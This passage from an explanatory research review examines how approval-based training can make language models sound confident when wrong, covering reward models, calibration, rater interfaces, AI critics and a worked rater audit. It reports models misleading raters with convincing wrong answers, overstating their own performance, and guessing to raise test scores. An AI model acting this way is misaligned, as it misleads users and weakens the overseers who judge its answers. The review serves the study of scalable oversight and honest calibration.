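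Several controls link this loss to warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. Their answers were shorter, but length explained little of the increase in errors. Most importantly, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did nearly as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower.

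This training used no raters or rewards, so it can't show whether people approve warm but wrong answers. But it suggests that training a model to be warm because users prefer it may cause mistakes that no rater approved. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and the researchers suggest that this is why warmth and honesty can conflict. The cold rewriting changed style just as deliberately and did little harm, so the risk doesn't apply to every change in style.

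### Which comparisons isolate approval as the cause

The experiments differ in what they held constant, so each supports a different causal claim.

| Experiment | Source of the reward or training data | Comparison that isolates the cause | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Human judgments and votes, through a reward model | Same training with a reward for correctness | Whether answers were right |
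| Wen and colleagues, programming | A rule based on how raters test programs | Same training with a reward for correctness | Whether programs were right |
| Liang and colleagues, shopping | A model playing the customer | Same training with feedback after the outcome | Satisfaction, but only with the trained versions |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A small verifier and an answer key | Helpful and sneaky roles | Whether solutions were right |
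| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model | Past changes in people's opinions | The same model without selection | Their own political opinions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Replies rewritten in a warm style | The same replies in a cold style | Nothing |

The reading experiment is the most direct evidence that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Only it combines a reward learned from human judgments, the model before training, a control with a different reward, and people who judge whether the answers are right. However, it covers only one small model and one kind of question. The shopping experiment shows more precisely why this happens, because it changed only the information the judge had when giving approval, but that judge was simulated.

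Research still lacks an experiment that trains two copies of a large model on human feedback, rewarding one whenever people approve its argument and the other only when the argument is also correct. The helpful role in the mathematics experiment was trained in nearly the same way as the second copy, and people judged its solutions more accurately as training went on. If the same result held with human feedback, the harm would come from rewarding persuasion without checking the answer, and developers could keep training models to explain themselves well.

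## Confident wording in released models and in reward models

Most of the controlled training runs used small models or a narrow range of tasks. Some developers release both a base model and the assistant they tuned from it, so outsiders can compare the two. If the assistant words its answers more confidently, training for approval may be the reason.

### Base models and their tuned versions

*Relying on the Unreliable* made this comparison with models from 2023. The researchers used 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and 49 instructions, 40 of which asked the model to express how certain it was. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain".

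In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. The Llama 2 family showed a similar reversal between base and chat models, although the smallest chat model still hedged more often than it expressed certainty.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Meta's chat models went through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so either could have changed their wording. If the people who wrote the sample answers for instruction tuning wrote confidently, the model would have learned to do the same before any rater voted. A base model also treats a request to state its certainty as text to continue, so its hedges may imitate whatever kind of document the request resembles. Outsiders can't check what else a developer changed between versions, because developers seldom disclose all their training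 data. Comparing models from different companies, as Hosking and colleagues did with Llama 2 and Command, adds more differences.

When the instructions did not ask for certainty or reasoning, at most about 5% of the answers contained a hedge or an expression of certainty, and the rest simply stated an answer. Researchers showed 25 people only the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People looked up about 90% of the hedged answers but relied on plain ones nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so a model can sound confident just by leaving out hedges.

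### Internal certainty and worded certainty

Unhedged wording is a problem only if the model has reason to doubt its answer. Internal certainty is the probability a model assigns to its answer, and worded certainty is how sure the answer sounds to a reader.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can directly read the probability a model assigns to each option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Training can therefore distort a model's internal probabilities as well as its wording, and a confident tone that matches a distorted probability is still misleading.

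This method doesn't work well for longer answers, because a model can express the same claim in many ways. Researchers instead ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how many of the new answers contradict a claim. If 3 of 20 new answers contradict it, the model's confidence in the claim is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that repeated sampling was the most robust of the signals it tested but takes a lot of compute.

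How certain a text sounds depends on its readers, so researchers collect human ratings and then train or instruct a model to reproduce them. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive texts sounded. On short answers, its scores correlated with people's at 0.88.

Even accurate internal probabilities may not show which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. They report that real confidence signals typically reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, where 0.5 means guessing. In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 gets 25% of its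 answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models hedge doubtful answers, and they define hallucinations as confident errors. Hedging doesn't help when a model is internally certain of a wrong answer. The hedges must also match the model's certainty about each answer, because readers can't tell which answers are doubtful if the model hedges everything.

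### How far current models' wording follows their certainty

In an early study, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found a weak correlation (0.3) between GPT-4's certainty and the assertiveness of its explanations. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain its verdict and score its own uncertainty. They adjusted these scores using statements with known verdicts and measured assertiveness with a model trained on human ratings.

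They also asked 467 Americans to rate the assertiveness of explanations. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the model's certainty, but the researchers had deliberately rewritten some explanations to sound more or less assertive, which weakens the correlation. Among explanations that kept their original assertiveness, it was 0.19. The certainty score was also the model's own stated estimate, not a probability taken from its internals.

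A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people, for instance by writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80% certain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence, and measured internal certainty by repeated sampling. For each hedge, they averaged the model's certainty across the sentences containing it, then used that average to predict its certainty in new sentences with the same hedge.

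The table gives results for some of the models. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' average certainty divided by the mean, so a low figure means the model uses all its phrases at about the same level of certainty. Unhedged sentences count as one of the phrases.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different question set | Spread across phrases | Correlation of phrase rankings between question sets |
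|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

A hedge's meaning was fairly stable within one set of questions but less stable across sets. The Gemini 3 models had the smallest errors but also the smallest spread, so their errors may be low only because all their phrases stood for nearly the same certainty.

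Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order on different question sets, but much of this agreement came from unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, a reader may learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from which hedge it is.

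Models also overestimate their own performance when asked to give a number. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared people with successive versions of four chatbots over two years. Both groups began overconfident, but only people adjusted their estimates after doing the task. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, tended to be less overconfident than the others. Trent Cash, the lead author, thinks it is still worth asking a chatbot how sure it is, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

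These studies show how tuned models behave, but none compares them with their base models. The evidence that tuning changed how often models hedge still comes from the 2023 models.

### Hedges in preference votes and reward models

Votes and reward models give more direct evidence about approval. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a reward model on questions about capital cities paired with stock phrases such as "I think it's". It also counted hedges and expressions of certainty in four preference datasets used to train the model.

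| Wording | Average reward | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Expression of certainty | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Expressions of certainty did not win votes. They were slightly more common in rejected texts, and people chose plain texts 9% more often. Hedged texts did worse than both, so the votes are better evidence that people dislike hedging than that they like bold claims.

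The rewards may explain why the RLHF models so often expressed certainty when researchers asked how sure they were. A plain statement earns the highest reward, but if a model has to say how sure it is, expressing certainty earns 2.68 points more than hedging.

The reward model's preference was also much stronger than the voters'. If its scores follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a plain statement would beat a hedge 99.7% of the time, but people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. This comparison is rough because a stock phrase about a capital city is an unusual input for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw reward models exaggerate a slight imbalance in the same way with technical jargon.

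The votes also can't show whether people disliked the hedges or the answers that contained them. In the same paper's MMLU test, 53% of answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. If the preference data have a similar pattern, some votes against hedged texts were votes against worse answers.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed this ambiguity by giving reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score added at the end. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10, and the other had a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. But preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models may have been reacting to something they had hardly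 seen in training.

The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on a test of common sense, before and after RLHF. The ratings were mostly high after RLHF and more varied before it.

This did not always make calibration worse. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF raised the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. But in their own results for Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, which cover six tests with and without step-by-step reasoning. For Mistral 7B without step-by-step reasoning, it rose on five of six tests, by less than two points each time.

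Accuracy explains the fall. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The table uses this sum to estimate Llama 3 8B's average stated confidence before and after RLHF.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 71.8% to 76.4% | 20.8 to 17.3 points | 92.6% to 93.7% |
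| Common misconceptions | 41.1% to 46.5% | 46.1 to 42.5 points | 87.3% to 89.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics, step by step | 54.8% to 73.9% | 43.7 to 25.7 points | 98.5% to 99.6% |

By this estimate, the model's stated confidence rose by one or two points and its accuracy by 5 to 19. Its confidence remained almost useless for finding its errors on the mathematics test, where the AUC was 0.51 before training and 0.52 afterwards.

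Leng and colleagues then changed the reward. One version scores the answer without its confidence rating and compares the result with a running average. Higher stated confidence increases the reward if the answer scores above the average and reduces it if the answer scores below. On the common-sense test, this cut the calibration error from 17.3 to 4.6 points, but the AUC stayed at 0.58. The model learned to state lower confidence overall without getting better at telling which answers were wrong.

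### Tests that reward guessing

Confident errors may also come from the way developers test models. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors begin in pretraining, because a model can't learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They then ask why later training doesn't teach the model to admit when it doesn't know.

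They argue that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty but may still score it below an answer with errors.

A model can score higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance, even if raters don't prefer a confident tone. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and gets 30 wrong.

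Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0, which means p > t.

When t is 0.5, each error subtracts one point, so the guessing model in the example scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the one that abstains still scores 60.

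This explains why models answer questions they should decline, but less about their tone, because a multiple-choice test gives the same point for "B" as for "I'm not sure, but B". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the decision about what to say, and that there are many other ways to signal uncertainty. They also base their argument on how tests are scored, and did not train models under different scoring rules.

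### What developers' researchers recommend

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. They want developers of established tests to stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty, because they think a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the established ones. Yona and Matias, who work at Google Research, write that model providers are often unwilling to give up correct answers to avoid errors. They want models to keep answering but hedge when they are internally unsure. These are researchers' proposals, and neither paper explains how OpenAI or Google rewards hedging when training its products.

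Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, puts more of the blame on what developers optimize. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, he calls the systems "plausibility engines" and says their creators optimize for goals like speed, user satisfaction and task completion instead of truth. Axios offers no measurements of its own. Klein's list includes both user approval and task success, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

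### Evidence that could separate the causes

To test the explanations, which predict different results, a developer could train copies of one instruction-tuned model on different rewards, then measure how often each copy guesses and how often it hedges the answers it gives.

| Reward | Answers when unsure | Hedges in the answers it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by raters who dislike hedges and refusals | More often | Fewer |
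| One point for a right answer, nothing otherwise | More often | Little change |
| Points for right answers, deductions for wrong ones | Less often | Little change |

Guessing alone can't show whether approval or test scoring is the cause, since both encourage it. Less hedging on questions that every copy answers would point to approval. The third column assumes that graders ignore hedges, which the researchers would have to ensure.

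The existing evidence fits a division of this kind but doesn't establish it. Test scoring can't explain why reward models penalize hedges and low confidence scores even when correctness plays no part. Wen and colleagues compared training for approval with training for correctness, but measured raters' verdicts and did not count hedges.

The researchers would also need to measure the internal certainty of the starting model and each trained copy, since some models may state a wrong answer plainly because they are sure of it. If the starting model gives varied answers to a question and a trained copy gives the same wrong answer every time, the training has removed the doubt itself, and comparing the copy's wording with its own certainty would not show this.

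## Trials of rating interfaces and rater training

Developers can also try to improve raters' verdicts before training on them. Researchers have tested changes to the question raters answer, the piece of text they judge, the help they get and their level of skill. Most of these trials measure how accurately people judge, and few then train a model on the improved verdicts.

### Separate questions about accuracy

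A single vote mixes accuracy with tone and length, so one remedy is to ask about each quality separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same workers judge answers to factual questions in two ways, with passages containing the relevant facts in front of them. The workers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one overall. They also read single answers and marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant or repetitive text, facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and missing information.

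Workers agreed more about each kind of fault than about which answer was better, and the narrower judgments were also easier to predict. A reward model trained to pick the more complete of two answers was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences.

Separate questions about an answer's qualities help only if raters judge each quality separately. The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgments of particular qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike and notes that the effect can occur even when people have good evidence that the qualities are independent. This probably happened when raters in the work by Hosking and colleagues marked down off-topic answers for factual errors. The effect can also raise scores, as when an answer gets a high accuracy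 score because it reads well.

Suppose an accuracy score depends 70% on what the rater finds by checking and 30% on the rater's overall impression. If polish improves the impression by 20 points, it still raises the accuracy score by 6. Asking about accuracy separately would remove most of the effect of polish, but not all.

Giving the two questions to different people, as Hosking and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either. Giving raters something outside the answer to check it against may work better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors rate critiques of code on several scales, including whether a critique caught a particular bug, whether it invented any bugs, and how helpful it was overall. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug.

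### Judging sentences and marked passages

Wu and colleagues also had workers mark where each fault occurred. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom chose exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore gave a reward for accuracy after every sentence. They trained one copy of a small model, T5-large, on these rewards and another on ordinary preference votes. The table shows how much of the text was free of faults, according to the reward models.

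| Training | Sentences without factual errors | Parts of sentences without irrelevant or repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Preference votes | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Marked faults | 81.6% | 51.3% |

These figures are biased toward the last model, because the reward models that graded it had also trained it. But workers who marked faults in 200 answers from each model also found the fewest factual errors in its answers. When the same workers judged which answers were better overall, they preferred the last model to the vote-trained model in 30.5% of cases, preferred the vote-trained model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the overall votes hardly reflected the improvement in accuracy that the workers had found by marking sentences.

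Training on votes also reduced factual errors in this experiment, but not in those by Wen and colleagues. The workers here could read the relevant passages, so wrong answers were easier to catch.

A separate accuracy score protects accuracy only if it has enough weight in training. When Wu and colleagues removed the accuracy reward, the share of sentences without factual errors fell to 64.0%, below the starting model's 73.5% on the same questions. The model stopped using the passages it was given and made up facts. Raters took about six minutes to mark the faults in one answer, as long as they took to compare four answers in all six possible pairs, so the same budget covers fewer answers.

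In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the parts of an answer they liked and disliked and to say why. A model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, producing pairs of answers that differed in only one place. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary votes. But the method still relies on what annotators like, so if one liked an invented statistic, training on these pairs would reinforce it more precisely than training on ordinary votes would.

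### Critiques and their false alarms

A developer can have a model point out possible faults to raters instead of asking them to look harder. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this with summaries of particular aspects of a text. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, Minecraft.

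In the trial, people listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the hidden flaw. People found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. They took about as long either way, apart from the extra time to write down more faults.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the faults people listed were real. The share of valid ones was almost the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%), but people listed more faults with critiques, so the number of false alarms also rose. The reported figures imply that valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and false alarms from about 0.23 to 0.39.

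Critiques made people judge more harshly. For model-written summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share of summaries in which people found a fault rose from 54% to 78%. Those summaries had no recorded flaws, so the lower ratings don't show whether the judgments were more accurate.

False alarms can cancel much of a critic's benefit. Suppose raters approve 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a critic finds fault with 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If raters reject everything the critic faults and judge the rest as before, they approve 6% of wrong answers and 49% of right ones. Approval of wrong answers falls by 24 points, but discrimination, the gap between the two approval rates, rises only from 40 points to 43. If raters recognize half of the false alarms and judge those answers as before, they approve 59.5% of right answers,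 and discrimination rises to 53.5 points.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critics on a more realistic task. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

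CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited the model's critiques often deleted some of its comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and had fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone.

The researchers then ran an earlier version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% figure covers only answers it had faulted. Some of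 those reviewers may also have believed a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with critiques, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which might make such training worse.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Seeing an answer's sources, rather than just a verdict, lets raters check it for themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten versions of a rating interface at Google DeepMind, with about 72 participants using each. Participants judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Nine versions showed different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

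The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had been unsure and was right 60.5% of the time. Participants without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those shown search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other version produced a significant improvement.

When the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, quotations raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it had reached the wrong one, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without help, so the quotations did no detectable harm. The two unaided figures would average about 67%, slightly below the 69.3% reported overall, so the gain may be a little smaller than it looks. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on sentences it had judged correctly, but made participants significantly less accurate than unaided ones on sentences it had misjudged.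 Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-turn debate, neither helped nor hurt.

These results agree with the experiment by Si and colleagues, in which search results helped people resist ChatGPT's wrong verdicts better than its explanations did. They also suggest dividing the work between the fact-checker and people. The fact-checker alone judged all 1,918 sentences with 87.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when it judged only the sentences it was confident about and groups of people voted on the rest, and to 91.3% when those people saw quotations.

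Raters also have to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed each of 208 participants an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research, and could click to open two source documents inside the interface. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. But in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over only 9.8% of the cited answers.

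| Explanation shown with the evidence | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The differences between the explanations could be due to chance. Every participant had the documents, so the trial can't show how much the documents helped. Even with them, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Those who trusted the system more, and so were more likely to accept its verdicts, also said they used the evidence less.

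Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. The same cue won approval for the invented figures in the example about open-access publishing, so raters who are shown evidence can be misled by the presentation of the source instead of the answer.

### When raters defer to the model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without its help. This seemed to show that people can use an unreliable model's help while catching its mistakes.

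Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from that trial in *Confirmation Bias*, an AAAI conference paper. They proposed a simpler explanation, that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. On the factual questions, people were most often right when they didn't chat with the model, and each extra turn of conversation lowered the odds of a right answer by about 7%.

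An invented example shows how this strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone without any checking. Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers. A person knows 40 of them and guesses the rest, getting 70 right. The model gets 75 right, spread evenly over the questions. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers on the other 60, of which 45 are right, the total is 85. But the person has accepted all 15 of the model's wrong answers on those 60. On a harder set where the person knows nothing, the total falls to the model's 75, and the person accepts every wrong answer, a false positive rate of 100%.

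The explanation fits only part of the earlier trial. The trial's other questions were about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so nobody could already know the answers. On these questions, conversation length had no significant link with accuracy. The link on the factual questions is only a correlation, and people may have talked longer about harder questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people discussed hard two-option questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

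In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They stated how confident they were, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The researchers told everyone that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

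People with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. They had committed to a view of their own before the research, which other studies have found can reduce overreliance, but it wasn't enough here.

Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong, although the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another explanation is that the research was too hard. Legal and medical experts, among others, judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on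 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, stresses that the experiments tested only simple methods on questions with two options. They don't show that stronger methods, such as debates over several turns, would fail, but they raise the standard for those methods, which should beat simply accepting the answers of a model that is usually right. Such methods remain mostly experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI developer using them in production.

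### Rewriting answers in one style

A developer could remove differences in presentation by having a model rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before raters see it. The closest available test used model judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined how much models favour their own answers, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same humorous style. The paper's score for this bias fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for the larger of two Qwen models and from 8.4% to 5.9% for the smaller. Part of the bias therefore came from style, but most of it remained. The trial had no human raters and the shared style was not neutral, so it provides little evidence about approval of wrong answers.

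Neutral rewriting also has drawbacks. The rewriting model may correct an error, introduce one, or drop a hedge that was a useful warning. Raters would also judge text that users never see, so the developer would need another way to find out whether people can follow the original answers.

Developers who collect votes from the public usually correct for style afterwards, as Arena does with statistical adjustments. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing models, supports this approach, arguing that many effects of style reflect ordinary human judgment and are hard to remove while people are voting. It also notes that an answer's opening lines may have too much influence and that an answer that appears faster may seem more reliable.

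### Practice, feedback and pay

Raters can improve with practice. In the trials by Jain and colleagues, unaided participants judged 75.1% of all sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after the group had done more fact-checking. Some of the gain may have come from weaker raters leaving the group. In the later round, search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. A developer who tests an interface on new raters may therefore choose one that makes experienced raters less accurate.

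Combining several raters helped too, raising accuracy in the first round from 75.1% for single verdicts to 80.6% for the majority verdict. Voting cancels raters' independent mistakes, but not a mistake most of them share, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident.

Practice without feedback may only make raters faster. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted a misleading adviser much less when they learned the right answer after each conversation. A developer could give similar feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and showing raters which ones they misjudged.

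The evidence on paying for accuracy is weaker. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models misled raters who earned more for correct verdicts. The experiment had no group on flat pay, so it can't show how much the extra pay helped.

### A worked audit

A team can measure how much presentation misleads its own raters before choosing a remedy. It needs questions with known answers, along with right and wrong answers from its own model. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by people differ from those a model makes, so real errors are better than planted ones.

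A model then rewrites every answer twice, once plainly and once with polish. The team should compare the two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, rather than comparing either with the original. Someone with the answer key checks that neither version has gained or lost an error. The team also has to decide what counts as polish. If it wants to test confident wording alone, it should keep the two versions about equally long. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a test of bias in model judges, controlled for length by keeping only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the preferred one.

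Each rater judges a mix of plain and polished answers but never sees both versions of the same answer. All answers appear at the same speed, and raters are asked only whether each one is correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their raters to consider formatting as well as content, which suited a study of preferences but would distort this one.

In the invented results below, two raters judged each of 400 answers, one seeing the plain version and the other the polished version, for a total of 800 verdicts.

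| Answers | Approved in both versions | Approved only when polished | Approved only when plain | Approved in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong | 44 | 40 | 16 | 100 |
| 200 right | 116 | 32 | 24 | 28 |

Raters approved 60 wrong answers when they were plain and 84 when they were polished, a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 42%. Approval of right answers rose from 70% to 74%, so discrimination, the gap between the two rates, fell from 40 points to 32.

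The same answers appear in both styles, so only answers with different verdicts in the two styles affect the result. If b answers win approval only when polished and c only when plain, out of N, then

effect = (b − c) / N

margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N.

For wrong answers, the margin is 1.96 × √(56 − 2.88) / 200, or 7.1 points, so the 12-point effect on false positives has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 19. For right answers, the effect is 4 points with a margin of 7.3. Discrimination therefore falls by 8 points, with a margin of √(7.1² + 7.3²) = 10.2 and an interval from about −18 to +2. The team can conclude that polish raises approval of wrong answers, but not that it makes raters worse at telling right from wrong. With 400 right and 400 wrong answers and the same percentages, the margin would be 7.2 points, just small enough for a fall of 8 to be statistically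 significant.

These margins assume that the verdicts are independent. If a few raters give most of the verdicts, the true uncertainty is larger. The team should estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of raters, keeping each rater's verdicts together, and recalculating the effect each time.

If the four kinds of answer were equally common, average approval would be 54%. Training on these verdicts would then probably discourage polished wrong answers, which at 42% are 12 points below the average, but only half as strongly as plain wrong answers, which at 30% are 24 points below it.

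To test a remedy, the team repeats the audit with the new interface and compares the two presentation effects. This comparison needs more data than the audit. If the remedy halves the effect from 12 points to 6, the team needs about 570 wrong answers per interface to reduce the margin of error on that improvement to 6 points.

The team should also check whether the remedy has only made raters stricter. Suppose model-written critiques cut approval of polished wrong answers from 42% to 32%, but also cut approval of polished right answers from 74% to 64%. The false positive rate is 10 points lower, but the gap between the two approval rates is still 32 points, so training would push the model towards correct answers no more strongly than before.
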